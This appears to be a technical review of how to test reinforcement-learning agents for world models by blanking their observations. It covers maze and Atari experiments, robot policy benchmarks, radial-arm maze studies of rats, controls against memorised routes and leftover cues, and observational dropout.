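An agent could cross a 40-step zigzag blind by following a memorised route, so success is not strong evidence of a world model. Within each experiment, the maze, starting point and goal stayed the same. The agents observed only their position, given as a row of zeros with a single 1 for the square they were on, and not an image of the maze. An agent could therefore succeed with a list of 40 moves, or with a table that gave the right list for each square where it might lose its sight. Ordonez and colleagues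 describe replaying the best remembered sequence as a straightforward solution. They preferred a neural network partly because it might generalise better, but they note that agents trained on a single maze and goal would fail on others.

They nevertheless call their algorithm model-based, in the sense that the network "can approximate a transition function of the environment". A good argument for this is that the recurrent network takes a hidden state and an action and outputs the next hidden state, which is the form of a one-step prediction. The agent can use the network to compare possible moves, including ones it doesn't make, by their predicted reward and value. Some networks also continued to work after many more updates than they had been through in training.

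The loss requires only accurate predictions of rewards and values, not a hidden state that represents the agent's position. In a maze with one goal, the value depends on how many steps remain. A hidden state that tracked the agent's progress along one route and the next correct move would be enough to finish that route. The training data also included wrong moves, so the network may well have learned more, but the test results don't show whether it did.

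Pushing the agent off its route in the dark would help separate the two explanations, provided its network receives the action the agent actually carried out. In the first maze, the agents chose one move in 20 at random during testing, so about a third of eight-step blind stretches contained at least one random choice. The published averages don't show how the agents coped with these moves. In the second maze, the researchers removed the random moves so that agents could not get past a mask by accident.

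### How well memorised movements can score

When the whole observation is blank, the agent's actions depend only on what it received earlier and on chance. Even a perfect planner is in effect carrying out a sequence that was settled when the lights went off. It differs from an agent with a memorised sequence only because it worked out the sequence for this maze instead of learning it in training. In a maze that the agent has practised, the two can behave identically.

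The Brute's Atari scores show how competitive memorised sequences can be in a deterministic game. The remedy in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* is "sticky actions", a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action. Random starting positions are a weaker remedy because the game is still deterministic after the start, so an algorithm can memorise one sequence for each starting position. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) also used sticky actions at 25% in all its experiments.

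Sticky actions work in Atari because a player watching the screen can see that something went wrong and correct it. No agent can do this in complete darkness, so sticky actions would cause even an agent with an excellent world model to fail. It is better to apply them while the lights are on, so that the agent enters the dark from a slightly different place each time but has had the chance to see where it is.

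Walking needs even less information than Atari. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, hop and swim by moving each joint in a repeating wave. The desired angle of joint i at time t was

aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where aᵢ sets the size of the movement, φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints and bᵢ its midpoint. The phase θᵢ advanced at one speed in one half of the cycle and at another in the other half. The researchers tuned about a dozen such numbers for each robot. The waves did not depend on any observation, although a standard low-level controller did read the joint angles to work out how hard to push.

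On a simulated cheetah, this method scored 2,400 points, against 1,770 for PPO and 10,538 for SAC, the strongest of the trained methods overall. On a swimming robot it scored 356, against 334 for PPO and 240 for SAC. When the researchers set one sensor to zero, the trained agents got worse but the wave-driven robots did not. Random pushes made the wave-driven robots perform worse, and Raffin and colleagues note that such a robot can't recover from a fall. A legged robot that keeps walking after its camera goes dark may simply be keeping up its gait.

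Robot policies that do receive camera images can also rely heavily on learned movements. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes that one common type of policy works much like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one and recalling the actions that went with it. When given a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced an action sequence from its training data. A black image also has a nearest match in the training data, so such a policy might produce smooth, purposeful movements in the dark without any memory of the scene.

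Tests that move or replace objects have found similar behavior. The policies in *LIBERO-PRO* succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks but failed when objects were moved a short distance. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that policies usually carried out the original task even when the instruction named a different object in the same scene.

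More recent tests show the same habit. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where each of six policies first closed its gripper. Five almost always closed it at the object's old place. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

The researchers then blocked different connections inside π0.5. By a stricter count, the policy had 29 successes before any blocking, 64 when they blocked the direct connection from the instruction to the actions, and 0 when they blocked the connection that runs through the image. The policy was therefore already using information about the object's new place, but a learned response to the instruction usually overrode it. With objects in their familiar places, the policy reached the right one in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct connection. Habit and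 vision lead to the same place there, so success can't show which one the policy is relying on, and the same is true in a familiar maze.

Some policies also continue an old movement because they have already queued it. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed the scene partway through a task, for instance by moving the target or shifting the camera. Success rates fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points across 14 policies. The loss remained when the policies were made to look more often, so queued actions weren't the only cause.

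### When to switch the lights off

A regular schedule, such as 20 steps of light followed by 20 of darkness, is easy to set up and repeat, but it has two weaknesses. An agent can wait for the light, as in the Internal Models tasks, and agents that move at different speeds face different tests. If the lights are on from step 40 to step 60 and off from step 60 to step 80, an agent that reaches a junction at step 55 can see it, but one that arrives at step 65 can't. The slower agent may score worse only because of when it arrived.

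Random schedules are harder to exploit, but the type of randomness matters. *MaskVLA* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies with the main camera image set to zero at random steps, for example 10% of them, to discourage the policies from memorising movements. Wrist cameras and joint sensors stayed on. Training this way raised average success on four simulated tasks from 63.0% to 79.8%. The same masking would be almost useless as a test of memory, because if each step goes dark independently with probability 0.1, a dark interval lasts 1.1 steps on average and only one in 10,000 reaches five steps.

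The alternative is to start intervals at random and give them a fixed length. Ordonez and colleagues did this in training. At each lit step the agent went blind with probability p/N, and it then stayed blind for N steps. The average lit period is N/p steps, so the share of time spent in the dark is

N / (N + N/p) = p / (1 + p).

With p = 0.5, the agent is blind for a third of the time, whatever the value of N. An experimenter can therefore lengthen the intervals without increasing the total amount of darkness. In the Delft mazes, agents with p = 0, which never went blind while collecting experience, did about as well as those with p = 0.5. The n-step loss had already trained the agents to estimate values without new observations.

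With random starting points, many dark intervals still contain no decision. A place-based schedule avoids this by switching the lights off wherever the agent has to decide, as the Delft masks did. However, an agent that gets stuck on a masked square may stay blind until time runs out. If the same place goes dark in every run, an agent could also learn to use the darkness as a signal, for example by turning left whenever its image goes black.

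The interval can combine these advantages if it starts when the agent reaches a chosen place and ends after a set number of steps. The Animal-AI configuration file can only set intervals by time, but the environment reports the agent's position at every step. A short program between the environment and the agent can therefore replace the image with zeros once the agent crosses a chosen line, without passing the position to the agent.

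*LIBERO-MAX* offers a good model for comparing dark runs with lit ones. It introduces a change when the robot's gripper first comes near a particular object. The experimenters first record a run without the change, then replay exactly the same actions up to that point before introducing it. In a lights-out test, this would make the lit and dark runs identical until the lights go off. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also measured the share of runs that reached the change and received an image afterwards, which ranged from 87.7% to 96.6%. An agent that never reaches the dark part of the maze has failed the task without being tested for a world model.

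### Making the darkness harder by degrees

In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) replaced the arena's rolling sphere with a four-legged agent. Its Internal Models test picks one of the environment's other tests at random and adds blackouts, which become longer and more frequent as the difficulty setting rises from 0 to 10. The environment randomises its layouts, but an experimenter can recreate any of them from a number called a seed, which makes it easy to run the same layout without blackouts. The designers reserved some seeds for future evaluations so that nobody can train on those layouts.

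These are improvements on the fixed tasks of the original testbed, but the single difficulty setting makes results hard to interpret. If an agent scores lower at level 8 than at level 3, the cause could be the length of each blackout, the number of blackouts or the total time in the dark. The setting may also make the underlying task harder, as it does in the environment's other tests. By default, the agent still receives its joint angles in the dark, so it may be able to keep walking and perhaps detect an obstacle. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz presented the environment without any agents' scores, so there is no evidence yet on how performance changes with difficulty.

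### New mazes, unpredictable timing and graded lengths

The best protection against memorised routes is to test the agent in mazes it has never seen. A few random starting points in one maze are not enough, because eight starting points and eight goals make only 64 routes, which a neural network could easily memorise. The agent must also be able to solve the new mazes when it can see. The maze-trained agent that Beyret and colleagues tested solved 99% of new mazes with its familiar 2 × 2 layout, but only 78% of 3 × 3 mazes and 55% of mazes with a scrambled layout. For this agent, new 2 × 2 mazes would be the best choice, because almost any failure in the dark would be due to the darkness.

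The agent must be able to see what it needs before its vision is switched off. The current Animal-AI environment can hold the agent still at the start of a run, as Voudouris, Slater and colleagues describe, which gives every agent the same time to look. The correct branch at the junction should be on the left in half the mazes and on the right in the rest. An agent that guesses will then be right half the time, and its chance of being right in 15 or more of 20 mazes is about 2%. If the correct branch first leads away from the food, an agent that heads towards the food's remembered position will take the wrong one. Fixed habits can also help animals in mazes, such as a rat's habit of visiting the arms of a radial maze in a set order.

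The dark interval should begin at an unpredictable time but still cover the decision. On the route with a single left turn, a 30-step interval includes both changes of action if it begins at any of 15 consecutive steps. The experimenter can choose one of those 15 at random for each run. In some runs the lights should stay on throughout, so that the agent can't learn to expect darkness as it approaches a junction.

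The experimenter should vary the length of the dark interval and the number of decisions in it separately. For example, agents could face 10, 20, 40 and 80 dark steps on a straight stretch, and then intervals of the same lengths that include one or two junctions. Each condition needs a fair number of runs, because even with 50 runs and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

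An agent that adds up its own movements should get gradually worse as the dark interval grows. An agent that only repeats its last action should do well on straight stretches of any length but fail when the interval contains a turn.

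## Removing other cues and fixed habits: lessons from radial-arm mazes

An agent with its vision off may still get through the maze by using other senses or a habit that happens to suit it. Psychologists dealt with both problems when they studied how rats remember where they have already looked for food. They mainly used the radial-arm maze, and most of the controls they developed for it have a direct equivalent for artificial agents.

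### The task and its two baselines

The psychologists Olton and Samuelson introduced the eight-arm maze in 1976. In the original task, described in the encyclopedia entry *Olton, David (1943-1994)*, the experimenters filled a food cup at the end of every arm before each daily trial, and the rats learned to enter each arm once. Returning to an emptied arm counted as an error. The usual score is the number of different arms a rat enters in its first eight choices.

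A rat that chose at random would miss any given arm eight times in a row with probability (7/8)^8. On average it would enter

8 × (1 − (7/8)^8) ≈ 5.25

different arms. If it chose at random but never went straight back into the arm it had just left, the average would rise to about 5.62.

A rat could also get a perfect score of eight without remembering places, by always entering the next arm clockwise. Taking every third arm works too, because the sequence 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 covers the whole maze. Hughes and Blight (1999) found that two species of shore fish used both a fixed order and spatial memory to solve a radial maze. When the maze had no landmarks, the fish tended to visit every third arm. A tortoise usually moved on by one arm each time when a curtain hid the room, but did so much less once the experimenters removed the curtain. Removing visual cues can therefore encourage fixed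 habits that make a test hard to interpret.

### Rats without sight or smell

The standard way to break up a fixed order of visits is to choose the rat's first few arms for it. Zoladek and Roberts (1978) did this with eight rats in *The sensory basis of spatial memory in the rat*. They opened three doors one after another, to make the rat visit those arms, and then opened all eight. In a further stage, they turned the central platform, with the rat on it, by up to a full circle before the free choices began.

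All eight rats did well at this. Zoladek and Roberts then divided them into four pairs. They blinded one pair surgically, removed another pair's sense of smell chemically, did both to a third and left the fourth untreated. They checked the loss of smell by timing the rats' search for a buried piece of cookie. On half of the trials they also played white noise to mask sounds, which made almost no difference (7.4 arms without noise and 7.3 with it).

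The experimenters then ran two harder tests. In the first, they turned the platform three full circles one way and two and a half back. In the second, they put the rat in its home cage for a minute, then returned it to the platform facing the opposite way.

The table gives the average number of different arms among the rats' first eight choices after the operations. The last two rows are calculations for imaginary rats with no memory of places, using the forced starts that Zoladek and Roberts describe.

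| Group | Free choice | Forced start | Forced start, platform turned | Many turns | Taken out and returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| No smell | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Blind | 7.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Blind, no smell | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Random choice (calculated) | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always the next arm clockwise (calculated) | 8.0 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

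The sighted rats remembered where they had been, because after a forced start they scored far higher than any fixed order of visiting arms would allow. They also depended on vision, since losing sight lowered their scores by about one arm, while losing smell had almost no effect.

The blind rats' results are harder to interpret. These rats did better than chance, and Zoladek and Roberts suggested that they tracked their position using the inner ear, which senses turning, and sensations from their muscles and joints. Disorienting the rats lowered their scores, as this explanation predicts. But the next-arm rule predicts almost the same scores in every test with a forced start. If the rat is forced into arms 1, 2 and then 3, and carries on clockwise, it enters five new arms. If the order is 3, 2, 1, it re-enters arms 2 and 3 and enters only three new ones. Turning the rat to face the other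 way changes where its circuit begins, which lowers the average to 6.0.

Zoladek and Roberts also found that the blind rats hardly ever repeated an arm they had chosen freely. In the two hardest tests, 81 of their 82 errors were returns to arms they had been forced to enter. The researchers took this as a sign of accurate short-term memory, but a rat going round the maze in a circle would make the same errors.

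The next-arm rule can't be the whole explanation, because it would have given the blind rats a perfect score in free choice. They also did about equally well however far the experimenters turned the platform in the original rotation test, whereas the rule predicts that a half turn would lower their score by two-thirds of an arm. With only four blind rats, though, a difference of that size would be easy to miss. The rats may have combined a loose habit with some sense of their own movement, and their total scores can't show how much each contributed.

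### Fixed orders alongside memory

Rats in a radial-arm maze often go from one arm to the one next to it, especially when the central platform is large. In *Response strategies in the radial arm maze*, Yoerg and Kamil (1982) tested ten rats on mazes with two sizes of platform. Moves to a neighbouring arm made up 36.7% of the total on the 34 cm platform and 62.8% on the 88 cm platform, probably because crossing the larger one took more effort. One rat often visited the arms in order from 8 down to 1. The rats scored between 7.7 and 7.9 on both mazes, so the habit made no measurable difference to accuracy.

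A habit might still fully explain the performance of the rats that have it. Dale and Innis (1986), in *Interactions between response stereotypy and memory strategies on the eight-arm radial maze*, tested this by interrupting rats with very strong habits. Four rats could see, and 81% of their moves were to a neighbouring arm. The share was 98% for six rats that had lost their sight before they ever entered the maze ("naive-blind") and 78% for four that had lost it after some practice there ("experienced-blind").

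After a rat had made three choices, Dale and Innis took it out of the maze for about 90 seconds. On half of these trials, they also turned the maze by 180°. The turn distinguishes a rat that avoids places it has visited in the room from one that avoids the physical arms it has visited, for instance because they smell of rat. Dale and Innis scored the turned trials both by place and by arm. The table shows the average number of new arms or places in the next five choices. Random choice would give 2.44.

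| Group | No interruption | Taken out, maze not turned | Maze turned, counting places in the room | Maze turned, counting physical arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Experienced-blind | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Naive-blind | 4.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The sighted rats avoided places they had already visited, presumably by using what they could see of the room, while the naive-blind rats avoided the physical arms they had already entered. Dale and Innis list scent, touch and movement as possible cues, but scent or touch seems more likely, because putting the rats back on the opposite side of the platform did not lower their scores. The experienced-blind rats seem to have started over after their first three choices. A rat that forgot those choices and then entered five different arms would average 5 × 5/8 = 3.125 new ones, close to both of their scores.

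Rats often dropped the habit when they were interrupted. On the trials where the maze stayed put, they had begun with three neighbouring arms in a row in 172 cases. In 116 of these, they did not continue the pattern after the interruption, and they averaged 4.37 new arms. If they had continued it from the arm they entered next, they would have averaged only 2.83. Sometimes they went round the other way, for example visiting arms 1, 2 and 3 and then 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Dale and Innis concluded that the rats relied mainly on memory and kept up the habit only while it was useful.

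They also argued from timing. In uninterrupted trials, 12 of the 14 rats paused in the centre once they had entered all eight arms. One naive-blind rat typically spent a second there before each earlier choice and 66 seconds before the ninth. The other two went straight into an arm they had already emptied, as one would expect from a rat that just follows a rule. Dale (1986), in *Spatial and temporal response patterns on the eight-arm radial maze*, reports the same pause in rats that always took eight neighbouring arms in a row, and concludes that even an extreme habit does not mean the animal depends on it.

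The pause is weaker evidence than the interruptions because a rat could stop at the right time by remembering only the arm where it started. Timing can still help show where a rat makes a decision. Brown and Cook (1986) reasoned that if rats decide where to go while on the central platform, the time they spend there should increase over a trial more than the time they spend in the arms. Most artificial agents choose an action at every time step, so they have no reason to pause. The nearest equivalent is stopping the search, or leaving the maze, once the agent has collected all the food.

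Confining the rat to the centre between choices can also disrupt a habit. Yoerg and Kamil describe an experiment on a 17-arm maze in which 20 seconds of confinement broke up the usual pattern of small turns without reducing accuracy. However, *Does the radial arm maze necessarily test spatial memory?* (2003) points out that confinement had become standard practice without any study designed to check that it prevents rats from visiting the arms in a fixed order. Confinement is an even less reliable control for an artificial agent, because a recurrent network could store the number of the last arm for as long as the experimenter holds the agent still.

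### The "In the dark" experiments

The clearest attempt to remove both outside cues and fixed habits came from Villanova University in the United States. *In the dark II* (Brown and Moore, 1997) notes that most earlier studies of blind rats, or of animals in darkness, lacked forced first choices, a turn of the maze partway through the trial, or both.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory shows why this matters. As Brown and Moore summarise it, Brown and Bing put rats in an enclosed 12-arm maze where they could see the room only after pushing open a door in an arm. The rats were very accurate when they chose freely, but when the experimenters forced the first six choices and then turned the maze, the rats avoided the forced places no better than chance. Their accuracy in free choice was therefore weak evidence that they remembered places.

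Brown and Moore removed the view of the room completely. Their maze had a closed plastic bin for a centre and white plastic tubes for arms, which let in light but no image of the room. They let each of 14 rats visit four randomly chosen arms, took it out for about a minute, turned the maze to a random position, and then put food only in the four places that the rat had not visited. The rats needed an average of 7.1 choices to find all the food, compared with 17.0 in a computer simulation of random choice.

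That comparison looks impressive, but random choice is the wrong baseline. A rat that started anywhere and went steadily round the maze would find the last of four randomly placed pieces of food after an average of

4 × 9/5 = 7.2

choices. The rats' total therefore doesn't show that they remembered anything.

Brown and Moore's stronger evidence is that the rats, in their first four free choices, were less likely to enter places they had already visited, even when those places now held different physical arms. A fixed order can't produce this result, because the experimenters picked the forced places at random. The rats also avoided the physical arms they had visited, perhaps because of a scent trail or small flaws in the tubes.

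Brown and Moore concluded that the rats were partly using signals from the inner ear or from their own movements. This is plausible, but they reached it by ruling out other cues, and some may have remained. They mention no masking noise, so sounds in the room could have helped the rats, and the light might have been slightly brighter on one side. The rats also glimpsed the room while they were out of the maze, which Brown and Moore suggest might have helped them recover their sense of direction.

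In another experiment, they lined the arms with black-and-white patterns that were always in the same places. The rats avoided the places and patterns they had been forced to visit. When the experimenters moved the patterns during the interruption, the rats no longer avoided either. In five choices they entered 3.1 arms with unvisited patterns, against 3.125 expected by chance. Brown and Moore inferred that the rats had combined visual and movement cues into one representation, so a conflict between the cues kept them from using either. Moving the patterns may instead have just confused the rats, whose avoidance of visited arms had been weak even before the change.

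The result is a warning that, in lights-out tests, an agent could perform poorly because the image that returns after a dark interval suddenly conflicts with its other signals, not because it lacks memory.

### Dark stages in studies of brain damage

Some researchers have added a stage in the dark to their maze tests to find out whether damage to a particular brain area matters more without vision. Vann (2018), in *Lesions within the head direction system reduce retrosplenial c-fos expression*, studied the lateral mammillary nuclei, which help the brain keep track of which way the head is facing. Seven rats with damage there did as well on an eight-arm maze as seven rats without it, even when Vann turned the maze by 45° after four choices and when she tested them in the dark.

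In the dark stage, a dim red lamp still gave 2.5 lux on the central platform, compared with 671 lux in the ordinary stages, and a curtain hid the room. Vann did not turn the maze partway through these trials or force the first choices, so scent trails or a fixed order of choices could have helped both groups equally. The result shows that the damage caused no additional loss in the dark, but not that the rats were relying on an internal sense of direction.

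In an earlier study, *Dismantling the Papez circuit for memory in rats*, Vann (2013) found that rats with damage to the mammillothalamic tract, a bundle of nerve fibres involved in memory, did worse than healthy rats when several cues were removed together. The rats visited one arm of a T-maze and then had to choose the other. The damaged rats were not significantly worse when both runs took place in the same maze. They were worse when the second run took place in an identical maze next door, where they couldn't use their own scent trail, and when Vann repeated that version in the dark. The scent trail had probably hidden their impairment in the same-maze test.

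### Forced starts and rotation for artificial agents

An experimenter could build an eight-arm maze in the Animal-AI arena from walls, with one yellow sphere of food in each arm. The food should be out of sight from the centre, for example around a short corner at the end of the arm. Otherwise, while the lights are on, the agent could look into each arm and see whether food remains. Yoerg and Kamil solved the same problem with food cups whose raised edge hid the pellets from rats more than 10 cm away.

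A program between the environment and the agent can force the first choices by steering the agent into three randomly chosen arms with the lights on. The agent should receive its observations as usual during this phase. If its network also takes the previous action as an input, that input should be the action the program carried out, not the one the agent would have chosen. The experimenter must not reset the network's internal state before the agent takes over, because that would erase the memory the test is meant to measure.

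The program should then turn the agent to face a random arm, leave the lights on long enough for it to see where it is facing, and switch them off. Now suppose the agent has no information about which arms it was forced to visit. Each arm it enters has a 5/8 chance of being new. Even if it makes five free choices without repeating itself, it will enter only

5 × 5/8 = 3.125

new arms on average. This limit applies to every fixed order, including any that the experimenter hasn't thought of. Over 40 trials, an agent following a fixed order would average more than about 3.35 only around 2% of the time.

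The random turn is necessary because, without it, an experimenter could easily mistake a fixed habit for memory. An agent that continued clockwise from the last forced arm would average 3.57 new arms in five choices, because it would not return to that arm, while an agent choosing at random would average 2.44.

A score well above 3.125 would show that the agent remembered something about the forced arms and could find others without seeing them. An agent could do this with just path integration and a list of visited arms.

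Rotating the arms can show what the agent uses to recognise a place. A simulated agent leaves no scent, but it can leave other traces, such as a box it has pushed aside, and the arms may also look different from one another. To separate these local cues from distant ones, the experimenter can give each arm its own wall colour and place large landmarks outside the maze. After the forced visits, the experimenter rotates the coloured arms by one or more positions and leaves the landmarks where they are. An agent that then avoids the colours it has visited is using local cues, while one that avoids the places it has visited is using the landmarks or its own sense of position.

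Dale and Innis's method of scoring the same choices both ways works here too. It is best to run this test with the lights on first, because an agent that recognises arms only by colour cannot recognise them in the dark. In Animal-AI, the experimenter would have to load a second layout after the forced visits without clearing the agent's memory.

Zoladek and Roberts turned the platform, which turned the rats but not the arms of the maze, so a scent trail would still have led to the right arms. Only their tests with blind rats that also could not smell controlled for this. Turning an artificial agent in the dark tests whether it can keep track of its direction, as long as it can sense the turn.

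### Signals that remain on in the dark

Beyret and colleagues borrowed a principle from animal psychology that an experiment should remove any cue that would let the subject succeed without the skill under test. Their example is smells in a maze. Their own environment has a comparable cue, a speed signal that stays on in the dark and covers movement forwards, sideways and upwards.

That signal makes path integration very easy. Since every turn is exactly 6°, the agent can work out its direction from its own actions:

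new direction = old direction + 6° × (right turns − left turns).

It can then update its position by adding its sensed movement in that direction:

new position = old position + speed × length of a time step.

A rat's estimates become less accurate as it moves because its senses are imprecise. The simulator adds no such error unless the experimenter builds it in, so an agent that had learned this arithmetic could find its way through a long dark interval with very little drift. The speed signal would also account for momentum and collisions with walls.

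The current version of Animal-AI can report the agent's health as well as its speed and exact position (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues). The table lists these and some other signals that an experimenter should check.

| Signal | Where it occurs | Possible use in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Both the 2019 and current versions of Animal-AI | Adding up the agent's path and noticing when it has hit a wall |
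| Exact position | Current version of Animal-AI | Heading for a remembered place without having to keep track of movements |
| Health | Current version of Animal-AI | Noticing food or harm, and perhaps telling how much time has passed |
| Joint angles | Articulated Animal AI, by default | Estimating movement from the agent's own steps |
| Collision or touch | Some robots and simulators | Following walls and finding openings |
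| Reward, if the network receives it | Depends on the agent | Learning whether an arm still contained food |

The most serious problem is giving the agent its exact position. Even without vision, a reactive policy could then get through a familiar maze by learning which way to move from each position. For the four-legged agent that Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz introduced, joint angles are equivalent to a rat's muscle and joint sense.

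Switching these signals off one at a time is not enough, because an animal may rely on one when another is missing. Zoladek and Roberts cite a 1936 study in which deaf rats that could see learned a maze as quickly as normal rats, but rats that were both deaf and blind did much worse than rats that were only blind. In their own experiment, they likewise tested four groups, removing sight and smell separately and together.

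An artificial agent is much easier to test this way, because the same agent can be used in every condition. Two signals, such as vision and speed, give four conditions: both on, only vision off, only speed off, and both off. Four signals give 16. If that is too many, the experimenter should at least compare switching off only vision with switching off every signal.

Setting a signal to zero can give the agent false information instead of removing the signal. A speed of zero normally means that the agent is standing still, which is wrong if it is moving through a dark corridor. Similarly, a position of (0, 0, 0) is a corner of the arena. Testing the agent with the lights on and speed set to zero can reveal this problem. If the agent already fails that test, its failure with both vision and speed off is weak evidence about what it can do without vision. A separate input that marks a signal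 as missing avoids the ambiguity, provided the agent has learned what the mark means.

Suppose an agent succeeds with its image black, and also succeeds without its speed signal when it can see, but fails when both are missing. The most likely explanation is that it uses path integration from sensed speed in the dark. If it still succeeds with every signal off, after a forced start and in a new maze, it must be relying on what it remembers from when it could see and on its own actions.

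## Deciding whether to train the agent in the dark

An agent that has never received a black image may fail in the dark simply because the image is unfamiliar. Its network has not learned how to respond to one, so the agent may act almost arbitrarily even if it has the memory and predictive ability it needs. Training the agent with dark intervals solves this problem, but it may also teach the agent the ability that the test was meant to detect.

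An experimenter should train the agent with dark intervals to find out whether its design can learn to act without vision, but has to test a finished agent as it is to find out what it has already learned.

### Flickering Atari games

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, trained agents on Atari games in which the whole screen went blank at each step with probability 0.5. They compared DQN, which receives a stack of recent frames, with a recurrent version that has an LSTM layer and receives one frame at a time. In Pong, the stack held ten frames and the recurrent agent learned from ten-step stretches, so both could use the same history.

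The recurrent agent won flickering Pong by an average of 12.1 points, while the frame-stacking agent lost by 9.9. Missing information can't explain this gap, because a stack of ten frames contains at least two visible ones 98.9% of the time, which is usually enough to estimate where the ball is going. The flickering game was apparently easier for the recurrent agent to learn.

It had no such advantage in most other games. The table compares agents that trained and played on normal screens with agents that trained and played on flickering ones.

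| Game | Recurrent, normal | Recurrent, flickering | Frame-stacking, normal | Frame-stacking, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,032 | 1,070 | 1,010 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 618 | 6,923 | 1,686 |
| Chopper Command | 2,070 | 1,330 | 1,460 | 1,450 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 414 | 519 | 436 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,048 | 1,739 | 2,363 | 1,824 |

Across ten flickering games, the two kinds of agent differed significantly only in Pong and in Beam Rider, where the frame-stacking agent did better. Like the random masking in *MaskVLA*, flicker tests memory only weakly, because its dark intervals last just two steps on average.

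Hausknecht and Stone also took their best agents from the normal versions of nine games and tested them with flicker. Both the recurrent and the non-recurrent agents lost a substantial part of their scores, but the recurrent agents kept more at every level of flicker. Some of this loss probably came from the unfamiliar blank screens rather than from missing information. In Asteroids, for example, agents trained with flicker scored about as well as agents with a normal screen, so the missing frames can't have contained much that an agent needed.

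Training with flicker did not make the recurrent Pong agent dependent on it. The agent played better as the experimenters restored more of the frames, and played nearly perfectly when it could see all of them.

### Observational dropout

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, used missing observations to make an agent develop a world model. In their method, observational dropout, an internal network M supplies a substitute whenever the agent can't see. If õ is the input to the policy and o is the real observation, the update rule is

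õ(t+1) = o(t+1) with probability p,

õ(t+1) = M(õ(t), a(t)) with probability 1 − p.

Freeman and colleagues call p the peek probability. (Their published equation has an inequality reversed, which would make p the probability of not seeing.) The policy chooses its action from õ alone and receives no signal indicating whether õ is real or generated.

The researchers adjusted M and the policy together, by trying many slightly different versions of both networks and moving towards those that earned more reward. They never trained M to match the real observations, so it improved only in ways that helped the policy do the task.

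The agent spends an average of (1 − p)/p steps in the dark between peeks. The table gives the main results for three tasks.

| Task | Performance | Average dark steps between peeks | Peek probability that produced the best M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Solved at p = 10%, and half the time at p = 5% | 9 at 10%, 19 at 5% | About 3–5% |
| Grid world | Depended strongly on the type of network used for M | 1 at 50% | About 50% |
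| Car racing | Good driving at p = 30% | 2.3 at 30% | About 40% |

"Best" means something different in each task. In cart-pole, it means that a new policy could learn inside M and then work in the real task. In the grid world, it means that M predicted the next view accurately. In car racing, it means that M's internal features were useful for driving.

In the cart-pole task, a cart moves back and forth to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. The agent observes five numbers, not an image. The web version of *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* confirms that a policy trained with observational dropout also worked when it could see at every step.

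They then trained new policies entirely inside M, using its outputs in place of the real cart and pole. The best of these policies could swing up the real pole but balanced it only briefly. In one version of M, trained at p = 5%, the pole balanced at a slant. M was less useful when trained at higher peek probabilities, because the original policy could do the task without it. M did better in this test than a network of the same size trained explicitly to predict the next observation, but not better than one ten times as wide.

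In the grid world, the agent collected apples and avoided fires while seeing only a 5 × 5 area. When the agent moves right, a good predictor should shift everything in view one square to the left and guess the new column. Freeman and colleagues got better scores when M was a convolutional network, which applies the same rule at every square, than when it was a fully connected network with about nine times as many parameters. A typical convolutional M trained at p = 75% predicted the next view reliably only when the agent moved down or right.

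The researchers could not interpret the outputs of the fully connected M as predictions, but policies trained with it did almost as well as those trained with the convolutional version.

For car racing, the researchers compressed each image into 16 numbers, and M predicted how those numbers would change. Its outputs, when turned back into pictures, showed small movements of the car relative to the track and upcoming bends. In one long dark stretch, M generated a bend that did not exist, and the error lasted until the next real image. M also tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view.

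### Does a useful model have to predict accurately?

A simplified version of the cart-pole task shows why a model can be wrong and still help. When the pole is nearly upright, its tilt θ follows

θ″ = kθ + u,

where θ″ is the tilt's acceleration, k depends on gravity and the length of the pole, and u is the effect of moving the cart. Suppose the controller sets u = −αθ − βθ′, where θ′ is the speed at which the tilt changes. This gives

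θ″ = −(α − k)θ − βθ′,

and the pole returns to upright whenever α is greater than k and β is greater than zero.

Suppose the true value of k is 10 but the model has 20. A controller with α = 25 and β = 5 balances the pole both in reality and in the model. But if nobody moves the cart, a tiny initial tilt grows about 12-fold in one second in reality and about 44-fold in the model. So the controller designed with the model works even though the model's predictions are badly wrong. Freeman and colleagues make the same argument with random models, many of which lead to controllers that balance the real pole.

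So when a policy learns inside a model and then works outside it, that is weak evidence that the model predicts accurately. The swing-up results are better evidence, because swinging the pole up is harder than balancing it, but they still don't show that M was accurate.

Whether M counts as a "world model" depends on the case. The cart-pole and car-racing versions roughly fit Wang and colleagues' definition, because they predicted some task-relevant effects of the agent's actions. The fully connected version in the grid world probably doesn't fit. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could learn to use features of M that are not predictions, in which case their method becomes a "strange sort of recurrent network". M's position in the design isn't evidence either way, because any network in that position carries information from one step to the next.

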